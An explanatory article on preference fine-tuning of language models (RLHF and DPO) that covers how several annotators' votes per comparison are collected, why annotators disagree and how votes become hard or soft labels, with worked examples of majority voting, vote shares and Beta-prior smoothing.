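# Training language models on aggregated crowd preferences, and what label errors do to the result

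## What preference labels are and how they train a language model

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from people's comparisons of responses. A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, has it write two responses to the same prompt, and asks people which one they prefer. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones and less likely to write responses like the rejected ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said in 2022 it had used to train ChatGPT.

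Comparisons work well for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tone or the right amount of detail. They are also easier to get than good examples because, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less skill than writing a good one. But people who compare the same two responses often disagree, so somebody has to decide how to record their votes in the training data.

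### Pairs, votes and labels

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses, and the people who compare them are annotators. Many interfaces let annotators record how strongly they prefer one response. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training. This signal, called a hard label, records which response won but not how close the vote was. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, used in training as the probability that people prefer the first response.

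Suppose five annotators judge two pairs of responses. They favor the first response by 3–2 on one pair and unanimously on the other. A majority label, which is a hard label, records both results as a win for the first response. Soft labels taken from the vote shares would be 0.6 for the split pair and 1.0 for the unanimous one. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) similarly defines the soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, for instance the mean of several yes-or-no votes. Applying a threshold of one half to the soft label gives the hard label, but the hard label doesn't preserve the vote split.

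The figure of 0.6 estimates the share of people who prefer the first response. A developer might instead want the probability that the first response is actually better, which the same five votes can also be used to estimate. Suppose one response is in fact better, both were equally likely to be better before the votes, and each annotator independently picks the better one four times in five. Each vote then shifts the odds by a factor of four. On the split pair, two votes on each side cancel and the remaining vote leaves odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. On the unanimous pair, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Both 0.6 and 0.8 are legitimate soft labels for the split pair, and the choice depends on which quantity the developer wants to estimate.

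"Better" here means better than the other response in the pair. Both may be wrong, and the preferred one may only be less wrong.

### From choices to scores

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some rule that connects choices to quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

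P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into about 0.73 and a gap of 3 into about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores have meaning.

The rule can also be used to calculate the gap from a preference probability p, as log(p / (1 − p)). If 0.6 is the right probability for the split pair, the gap between its two responses is about 0.41. For the unanimous pair, a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap. Five votes hardly justify that, which is one reason to be cautious about using raw vote shares as labels.

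The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one set of scores fits everybody. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this the preference homogeneity assumption. The paper proves that when groups in a population have different scores, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce the population's choices, even if the model fits each group separately.

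### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

The older training route grew out of work on video games. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between clips of gameplay, and by 2019 researchers had applied the idea to language models. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the sequence of steps that most later work followed.

It begins with ordinary supervised training on example answers, about 10,000 of them for InstructGPT. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, a language model is a policy, and the policy at this point serves as the reference policy, π₀. Developers then sample pairs of responses, collect annotators' choices and fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. For a winner W and a loser L, its loss is

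−log σ(r(W) − r(L)),

which falls as the winner's score pulls ahead. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Developers usually make only one pass over the data, because more invites overfitting.

In the reinforcement-learning phase the policy π writes responses to prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts π to increase

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

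The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. It is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y that the policy generates. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

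### Direct Preference Optimization

The route through a reward model requires several models and an often unstable reinforcement-learning run. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss on the pairs can replace both, because the best policy for the objective above has a known form. The derivation is short. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = −β log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

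The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, since it need not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then equals

−β × KL(π, q) + β log Z.

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match. The best policy is therefore q, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

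Taking logarithms gives log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, but it is the same for both members of a pair. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes it:

log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) = (r(A) − r(B)) / β.

The left side is the log-ratio margin, which is the change in A's log-probability relative to the reference policy, minus the same change for B. At the optimum, this margin equals the score difference divided by β. Shirali and colleagues start from this equation in their study of divided populations.

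A small β can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty in the model, even when the data contain no errors. Suppose the split pair has a score gap of 0.41. With β = 1, the margin is also 0.41, and the policy's odds of writing the first response rather than the second grow by a factor of 1.5. The factor is 2.25 with β = 0.5 and about 58 with β = 0.1. A policy that started out indifferent between the two responses would therefore match the 60–40 vote only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it would write the second response less than 2 percent of the time that it wrote either.

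Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the margin, written m, into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores and trains the policy directly. For a winner and a loser, the loss is

−log σ(β × m), where m = log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − log(π(L)/π₀(L)).

Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to σ(−β × m). The weight is large while the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin m grows, but it never reaches zero at any finite margin. With hard labels, the split pair and the unanimous pair get the same weight at the same margin, and training pushes both toward a preference probability of 1. The simplest losses that accept soft labels would stop pushing the split pair at a probability of 0.6, where m is 0.41/β.

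The loss constrains only the difference between the two responses. Lambert reports that training often lowers the probability of both, and lowers the loser's by more. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to responses that aren't in the data. The margin equation describes an ideal optimum, which a real run on a finite set of pairs only approaches.

In the original experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO spread after the open model Zephyr-Beta was released in October 2023. Several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, though Lambert judges the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes preference training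 as one of several stages, which also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and distillation from specialist models. Many open preference datasets now use labels from an AI judge, while leading companies still regard human comparisons as a competitive asset.

### Why five people split three to two

Neither route takes into account why a vote was close. Suppose the split pair contains two solutions to an arithmetic problem, and two annotators voted for the wrong one because they overlooked a mistake in its third line. The correct label is then 1, but the votes give 0.6. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for such cases, meaning unwanted variation that hides the true label, and attributes it to inattention, unclear guidelines and plain error. The remedy is to recover the true label by clarifying the instructions,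 collecting more votes or giving reliable annotators more weight.

The two responses might instead be almost equally good. Lambert reproduces a real request for feedback from ChatGPT in which the two candidates have nearly the same content. An annotator who has to choose between such responses picks more or less at random and might choose differently the next day. Neither choice is an error, and more votes would only show that about half of annotators prefer each response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes ties as shared indifference, not noise. A label near 0.5 is accurate here, whereas a hard label would train the model to reproduce a nearly random choice. Leaving the pair out of training would do little harm.

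Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. In MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. If three people prefer the thorough answer and two the brief one, and all five would vote the same way again, then 0.6 reflects a real split in the population. Treating the two dissenters as mistaken erases a preference they hold, and more careful annotation would not change their votes. A developer can keep the 0.6 in the label, adapt the model to the individual user, or have the model ask how much detail the user wants.

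One vote can contain more than one of these. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. For example, different groups of readers may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

What a developer should do by default depends on how common each source of disagreement is. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators diverged on about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Differences over length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and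 prompts open to more than one reading in 20 and 22 percent. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14 and 24 percent. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error.

That is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as a mistake, but the percentages don't measure how much disagreement comes from each of the three sources. The study excluded pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, which removed much of the near-equal group before counting. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. When one response is long and the other short, disagreement can look like a difference in taste, even though a hurried annotator may have picked either one.

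Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced-choice votes, where each person votes once and has to pick a side, cannot show why a crowd is split. They describe a comparison by the crowd's average lean, the lasting differences between people, and the probability that a person's honest response would be neither option. Forced votes reveal only the average lean. An even split could come from identical people who each answer at random, two camps with fixed, opposing preferences, or a crowd in which nobody has a preference. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help, because all three crowds produce the same distribution of votes.

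Two changes to the questions help distinguish noise, lasting differences between annotators and missing preferences. The first is to have some annotators judge the same pair twice. If two people disagree more often than one person contradicts an earlier answer, the gap reflects lasting differences. The second is to let annotators abstain, which measures missing preferences directly. In simulations with matched vote shares, Saravanan and colleagues tested rules for choosing whether to remove noise, personalise or ask for more information. A rule that used only forced votes stayed near chance, while one that also used repeats and abstentions reliably recovered the right choice. Repeats still cannot distinguish an annotator who misreads the guidelines in the same way each time from one with a settled taste.

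## Collecting several judgments per comparison

### What the votes are for

When an annotator reads the guidelines differently from the developer, the resulting vote is a mistake only if the annotator's job was to apply the developer's standard, and it is useful data if the job was to represent a population of users. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind. Annotators acting as extensions of the designers judge each case as the designers would if they had the time. Annotators acting as sources of evidence inform the designers about a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is right, or about a community's opinion, such as whether a word is offensive. Annotators acting as holders of authority decide the question on the public's behalf.

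If annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, the designers can freely overrule them. If annotators' judgments are good evidence, the designers can't rationally ignore them, though better evidence may outweigh them. If annotators have authority, the designers have reason to comply even when they think the annotators are wrong. Coyne adds that annotators could plausibly have such authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the designers consent to it.

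The annotators' role also determines how their votes should be aggregated. When annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers' view is the single target, so a 3–2 vote is treated as three correct answers and two errors. A majority label suits this case, and it can also suit questions of fact. By an argument that goes back to Condorcet, if annotators err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them. Five annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority 94 percent of the time. But if the question is what a community thinks, the label should be the vote share, because the aim is to estimate how opinion is split.

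Coyne leaves the choice open under authority because it depends on what is fair. Majority rule is the usual starting point. People who lose one vote may accept the result because they can expect to win others, but that defense is weak for a group that loses every time.

Coyne warns that a percentage of votes can mislead when the question is factual. The posterior probability that a label is correct, such as the 0.8 calculated earlier for the split pair, avoids this problem and, unlike a majority label, shows how much uncertainty remains.

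Annotators can stand in for a model's designers or serve as a sample of the public, and a developer who confuses the two roles can invalidate the results. The InstructGPT paper states that its researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. This screening makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers, but it would ruin an estimate of public opinion. Agreement among annotators is likewise a reasonable quality check when there is one right answer, but a poor one when the aim is to measure how opinion divides. Unlike the InstructGPT project, early work at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

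Coyne recommends asking a separate question about each quality of a response. Designers may decide the tone, knowledgeable annotators can check the facts, and a representative sample of people can report whether the response offends them. Asking only which response is better leaves each annotator to guess whose standard applies, and Coyne suggests that this guessing may partly explain why agreement is often low.

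### How many votes, and on which pairs

Suppose a fraction p of a population prefers the first response, and M people drawn at random from that population vote. The standard error of their vote share, which is the typical distance between it and p, is

√(p(1 − p) / M).

When 60 percent of a population prefers one of two responses, the standard error of the observed vote share is about 0.22 with 5 votes, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Five votes are too few to reliably distinguish this 60–40 split from an even split or an 80–20 one. The majority of a five-person panel picks the less popular response 32 percent of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel does so 15 percent of the time.

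The formula fails for unanimous votes if the observed share replaces p, because a share of 1.0 gives a standard error of zero. Yet five people drawn at random from a population that splits 55–45 would all choose the more popular response about one time in twenty. Smoothing keeps the standard error above zero by pulling the shares from small counts toward one half. The formula also doesn't account for a badly chosen panel. A hundred votes from a narrow pool of contractors give a precise estimate of those contractors' preferences, which may differ from the wider population's.

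Collecting more votes per pair means labeling fewer pairs for the same money. A budget of 10,000 votes can cover 10,000 pairs with one vote each, or 2,000 pairs with five votes each. If every annotator independently picks the better response 80 percent of the time, one vote per pair yields about 8,000 correct labels and 2,000 wrong ones. Taking the majority of five votes yields about 1,880 correct labels and 120 wrong ones. This lowers the error rate from 20 percent to about 6 percent, but the dataset has a fifth as many pairs.

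For fitting a single model of average preferences, there is a good theoretical case for collecting more pairs rather than more votes per pair. The model learns from all the pairs together, so random errors partly cancel across similar ones. A new pair also adds a new comparison, while a fifth vote on an old pair only refines an existing estimate. Repeated votes are more useful when the developer needs to know about particular pairs or people. Estimating annotator reliability from votes alone requires annotators to judge some of the same pairs. A test set needs trustworthy labels, and a single vote can't show that people disagree about a pair. To cover many pairs and still get repeated votes, a developer can collect one vote on most pairs and many votes on a random subset.

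The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Generating a response is cheap compared with paying someone to judge it, so a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and send only the most informative pairs to annotators. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs those are for DPO. They measure a policy's shortfall, which is how far its value on the usual objective (average score minus the KL penalty) falls below the best achievable. With n labeled pairs, they prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall that are both proportional to

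(1/n) × tr(I Σ⁺).

The matrix Σ measures how strongly the chosen comparisons respond to each change in the model's parameters, and Σ⁺ is its generalized inverse. The matrix I measures how much each change would alter the policy's output, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The expression is large when the comparisons reveal little about changes that would greatly alter the output. In a model with one parameter, it becomes I/(nΣ), so choosing pairs that double Σ would lower it as much as doubling the number of labels.

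The ideal choice of pairs depends on the best policy's parameters, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues use the reference policy's parameters instead, and prove that this works nearly as well if the two sets of parameters are close. In their simulations, choosing pairs this way worked better than sampling them uniformly. Sampling the responses that the reference policy was most likely to generate did poorly, and barely improved as the budget grew.

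The study also tested the method on real language models. When GPT-2-large was trained on just 175 comparisons of movie-review text, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between sentiment score and distance from the reference policy than arbitrary pairs did. Another experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a pool of 160,800 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the selected pairs gave higher win rates than an arbitrary set of the same size. Both models are small by current standards. The theory also assumes that a single set of scores explains everyone's votes, and the study doesn't compare one vote per pair with several.

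Annotators' accuracy also depends on which pairs they see, since a large difference in quality is easier to spot than a small one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) illustrate this with a calculation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They draw the scores of two responses from the same Gaussian distribution and set the probability of a correct vote to σ(a × gap), where a is the annotator's skill and the gap is the absolute difference between the scores. Average accuracy then depends only on a² times the variance of the scores, so better annotators and more varied responses have the same effect. Accuracy is 67.5 percent at the lowest value they consider, 72.5 percent at twice that value, 77.8 percent at four times and 84.3 percent at ten times.

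Easy comparisons get cleaner labels, but that alone doesn't justify collecting only easy ones, because their answers are mostly predictable and each vote reveals less about the score gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information one vote gives about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the voter prefers the first response. This falls from 0.25 when two responses are equally good to about 0.05 when their scores differ by 3.

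Sun and colleagues suggest another way to widen the gaps, by comparing responses to different prompts. They prove that this raises average accuracy under fairly general assumptions. Such comparisons can train a reward model, but they don't fit standard DPO because the normalizing sum Z differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

### What to record with each vote

If a developer stores only the winning response, the other information about the comparison can't be recovered later. The most useful thing to add is a stable, anonymous code for each annotator. A developer needs this code to compare a person's answers to a repeated question, estimate that person's reliability or check whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. The order in which the two responses appeared on screen is also worth storing, because some annotators favor one position.

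In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) recorded each vote as a win for one response, a win for the other or a tie. When they combined the votes with equal weight, about 12 percent of pairs in each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were tied. They dropped those pairs because the losses they used need a winner, though a loss that accepts soft labels could keep them at 0.5. They also excluded tie votes when measuring how far annotators agree, reasoning that a neutral annotator isn't contradicting anyone.

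The vote share doesn't measure how strongly annotators prefer a response. If all five annotators find one response slightly better, the share is 1.0. If three strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the share is 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model would assign a much larger score gap to the first pair, even though the preferences there are weak. A developer who wants to know how much better a response is has to ask annotators and store their answers.

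Annotators can also report how confident they are, as they did for MultiPref, but these reports look like a weak filter when used alone. Huang and colleagues used them to remove the pairs annotators were least confident about before training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions scored by an AI judge, the win rate rose from 43.7 to 45.2 percent. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test of conversation, the raw win rate fell from 39.5 to 38.7 percent, but the rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers rose from 35.6 to 36.1 percent.

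Few public datasets keep several judgments per pair. MultiPref, the disagreement set of HelpSteer2 and the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) are three that do, in different ways.

| Dataset | Pairs | What it keeps | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | Four judgments per pair from a pool of 227 identified annotators, with confidence | Some annotators judged very few pairs |
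| HelpSteer2 disagreement set | 11,824 | Several annotators' scores for each response | No annotator identities |
| SHP | About 385,000 | Reddit scores for both comments | Nobody voted on the pair as such |

MultiPref holds nearly 42,000 judgments, an average of about 184 per annotator. Some annotators judged only a few pairs, though, and Huang and colleagues could not get stable reliability estimates for them. The annotators include both ordinary annotators and domain experts, so the two groups can be compared.

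In HelpSteer2, an annotator's vote has to be derived from the difference between the scores they gave the two responses. The dataset doesn't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the record instead, which gave them six stand-in annotators for RGPO, their training method. They found that scoring habits differed systematically between positions, so position carries some information. But the annotator listed first for one pair may not be listed first for the next, so a position's error rate may not describe any actual person.

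SHP is far larger because it uses votes that Reddit users had already cast. Each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the preferred comment is the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) despite being posted later and having less time to collect votes. Users voted on comments one at a time, and many may have seen only one of the two. If the comments scored 300 and 100, recording a vote share of 0.75 would be a mistake, because the scores don't come from 400 people choosing between them.

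### Whether the answers are preferences

More votes and better records help only if annotators have preferences to report. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always hold the opinions they report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data has the same weakness. Some answers express a settled preference, but an annotator with no opinion may answer just to be cooperative, and others form a view on the spot from whatever detail stands out, or misunderstand the task.

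Saravanan and colleagues recommend repeating questions and also propose varying conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of an item or the order of the two responses. A developer can also compare answers to different items that involve the same value. A person whose answers change has probably given at least one that doesn't reflect a stable preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20 percent of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers then read 44 cases in which identical exchanges had received clearly different ratings, and judged that 57 percent showed no real opinion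 and 32 percent showed an opinion formed on the spot. Because these cases were selected for their inconsistency, the percentages don't measure how often ratings in general reflect no real opinion.

For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, and nearly two thirds were written to fall near the middle. Some had near-duplicates. On pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

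Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in that person's ratings of random sets of prompts of the same size. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. The inconsistent annotators were therefore more lenient as a group, so averaging the labels would not cancel out their influence as it would random noise.

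The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6 percent of prompts, but their detailed results give a lower figure. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the label on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 flips is 11 percent, and only the sum of the two counts, 28, comes close to 18.6 percent. Even 11 percent is a large effect, though any change of panel is most likely to flip the majority on borderline prompts.

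A flipped label isn't necessarily a correction, because the filter removes people who see less harm, and their leniency may be a real minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't appear to target a recognizable social group, though people can share an opinion without sharing a demographic profile. Li and colleagues did find that harm ratings follow personal traits to a small but systematic degree. Annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings. Traits alone explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and combinations of traits about 7 percent.

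The ratio is also questionable because it compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who rates a question about self-harm statistics at 10 and a request for self-harm instructions at 95 will show wide variation within the theme, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 will show almost none. The filter may therefore keep people who judge by topic and drop people who consider the details of each request.

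The experiment used ratings of single prompts, while preference training mostly uses choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering improves the model trained afterward.

Exact repeats avoid the problem of comparing different prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. For someone who gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, 20 repeats measure consistency with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is enough to identify people who answer nearly at random, but not to finely rank the rest.

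Repeats are impractical when ordinary users do the judging. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they meant by their own questions, but they have no obligation to read carefully, and the company can't easily plant test questions among their prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with models of unequal strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, should choose it with probability

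1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 percent of the time, a half-attentive user 62 percent and a careless one 50 percent. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their past choices, without using the prompts or responses, and the developer then excludes the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. Keeping the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive raised a DPO-trained model's win rate against the same model before training by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. In one setting, the win rate rose from 58 to 64 percent. When the same model wrote both responses, μ was 0.5, so the choices contained no information about attentiveness and filtering did not change the win rate.

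The simulation leaves out users with unusual tastes, since every attentive choice came from the same reward model. The main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, although Cai and Li suggest grouping users when it isn't. A user who reads carefully but often prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would get a low attentiveness score, so the filter would discard their votes.

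## Turning equal votes into a preference probability

The simplest aggregation rules give every annotator equal weight. They suit datasets that don't identify annotators, or where most annotators judged too few pairs for a developer to estimate their reliability.

### Majority vote

If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability 0.7, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of five 84 percent and a majority of nine 90 percent. For three annotators, the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists the assumptions behind majority voting: annotators are equally reliable, and their errors fall uniformly at random. If several annotators misread the guidelines in the same way, extra votes improve accuracy less than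 these figures suggest.

The 84 percent is an average over close and lopsided votes. With five such annotators, 44 percent of pairs split 3–2. On those pairs the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single annotator, because the other four votes cancel. The majority is right on 93 percent of 4–1 votes and 99 percent of 5–0 votes. A majority label gives every winner a 1, regardless of the margin.

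Majority labels also make a preference look more widely shared than it is. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs on which 60 percent of people prefer the longer response. At the error rates given earlier, a reward model fitted to the majority labels would learn a probability of 0.68 with panels of five and 0.85 with panels of 25, so larger panels move it further from the population's 0.6. One vote per pair would give 0.6 on average.

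In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) link majority labels to questions with a true answer and consider soft labels more natural for subjective questions.

### Vote shares from small panels

The obvious soft label is the vote share, v₁/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the numbers of votes for the two responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train reward models on datasets that include MultiPref and HelpSteer2. If the panel is a random sample, the vote share is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the panels a developer might have drawn equals the population's share.

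Any single vote share can still be far from the share in the whole population, and small panels often produce extreme ones. A 5–0 vote gives a label of exactly 1, but a response that 90 percent of people prefer wins 5–0 about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and one that 80 percent prefer does so about a third of the time. With one vote per pair, the share is always 0 or 1. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends averaging the votes when a pair has several, and its loss reduces to ordinary DPO when a pair has only one.

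### Adding imaginary votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, derive a label that avoids these extremes. Their method, Vote-based Preference Optimization, treats the population's share θ as unknown and starts from a Beta(c, c) prior, a distribution over θ whose density is proportional to

θ^(c−1) × (1 − θ)^(c−1).

The two exponents are equal because the order of the responses in the dataset is arbitrary, so neither response should start ahead. At c = 1 every value of θ is equally plausible, and a larger c concentrates the prior around one half. If people vote independently, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂. Multiplying the prior by this adds the exponents:

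θ^(v₁+c−1) × (1 − θ)^(v₂+c−1).

This is a Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c) distribution. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the label is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The formula is equivalent to adding c imaginary votes to each side. Cho and colleagues chose the mean because it has the smallest expected squared error of any single estimate. They considered drawing a new θ from the distribution at every training step, but preferred a fixed number for its stability. The expected loss is the same either way because cross-entropy loss is linear in the label.

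| Votes | Vote share | Smoothed label (c = 1) | Probability that the majority is right, if each voter is right 70 percent of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 14–9 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 15–14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 101–9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

The last column gives the posterior probability that the majority is right, which depends only on the size of the lead. It is the same for the 5–0 and 14–9 votes because both have a lead of five. Their smoothed vote shares, 0.86 and 0.60, estimate population shares rather than the probability that the majority is right.

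The three largest counts come from Cho and colleagues' example of a Reddit thread about cutting the sugar in recipes, where four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Hard labels treat the lead of 15 over 14 like the lead of 101 over 9. The derivation assumes that each vote is a choice between the two comments, but these scores, like other SHP scores, don't record such choices. For 14–9, the estimator gives 0.60, close to the raw share of 0.61, though Cho and colleagues present the 0.60 as a sign that it allows for limited evidence. Smoothing matters mainly for small panels. It lowers the label for a 5–0 vote by 0.14 and the label for 101–9 by less than 0.01.

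A smoothed label doesn't preserve the number of votes behind it. With c = 1, votes of 2–1, 14–9 and 59–39 all become 0.6.

### Choosing c

The smoothed label is a weighted average of the vote share and one half. With N votes, the vote share has weight N/(N + 2c). For five votes, that weight is 71 percent at c = 1 and 33 percent at c = 5.

A developer can estimate c from how often annotators agree. Two random annotators agree on a pair with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². Averaged over the Beta(c, c) prior, this gives an agreement rate of A = (c + 1)/(2c + 1), and therefore

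c = (1 − A) / (2A − 1).

The common choice of c = 1 fits a dataset in which two annotators agree on two thirds of pairs. If they agree on 75 percent, c should be 0.5, and a 5–0 vote becomes a probability of 0.92. If they agree on 60 percent, c should be 2, and the same vote becomes 0.78. A developer can also withhold one vote from each pair and choose the c whose labels best predict the withheld votes.

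Cho and colleagues instead compared trained models. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 49 percent at c = 0.3, 57 percent at c = 1, and 53 percent at c = 10. The change in c is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.3 and 1. Even for scores of 2 and 1, it moves the label only from 0.64 to 0.60, and for larger scores the label barely changes. Variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation, and the reported error of about 1.5 points is roughly what judging only 805 prompts would produce.

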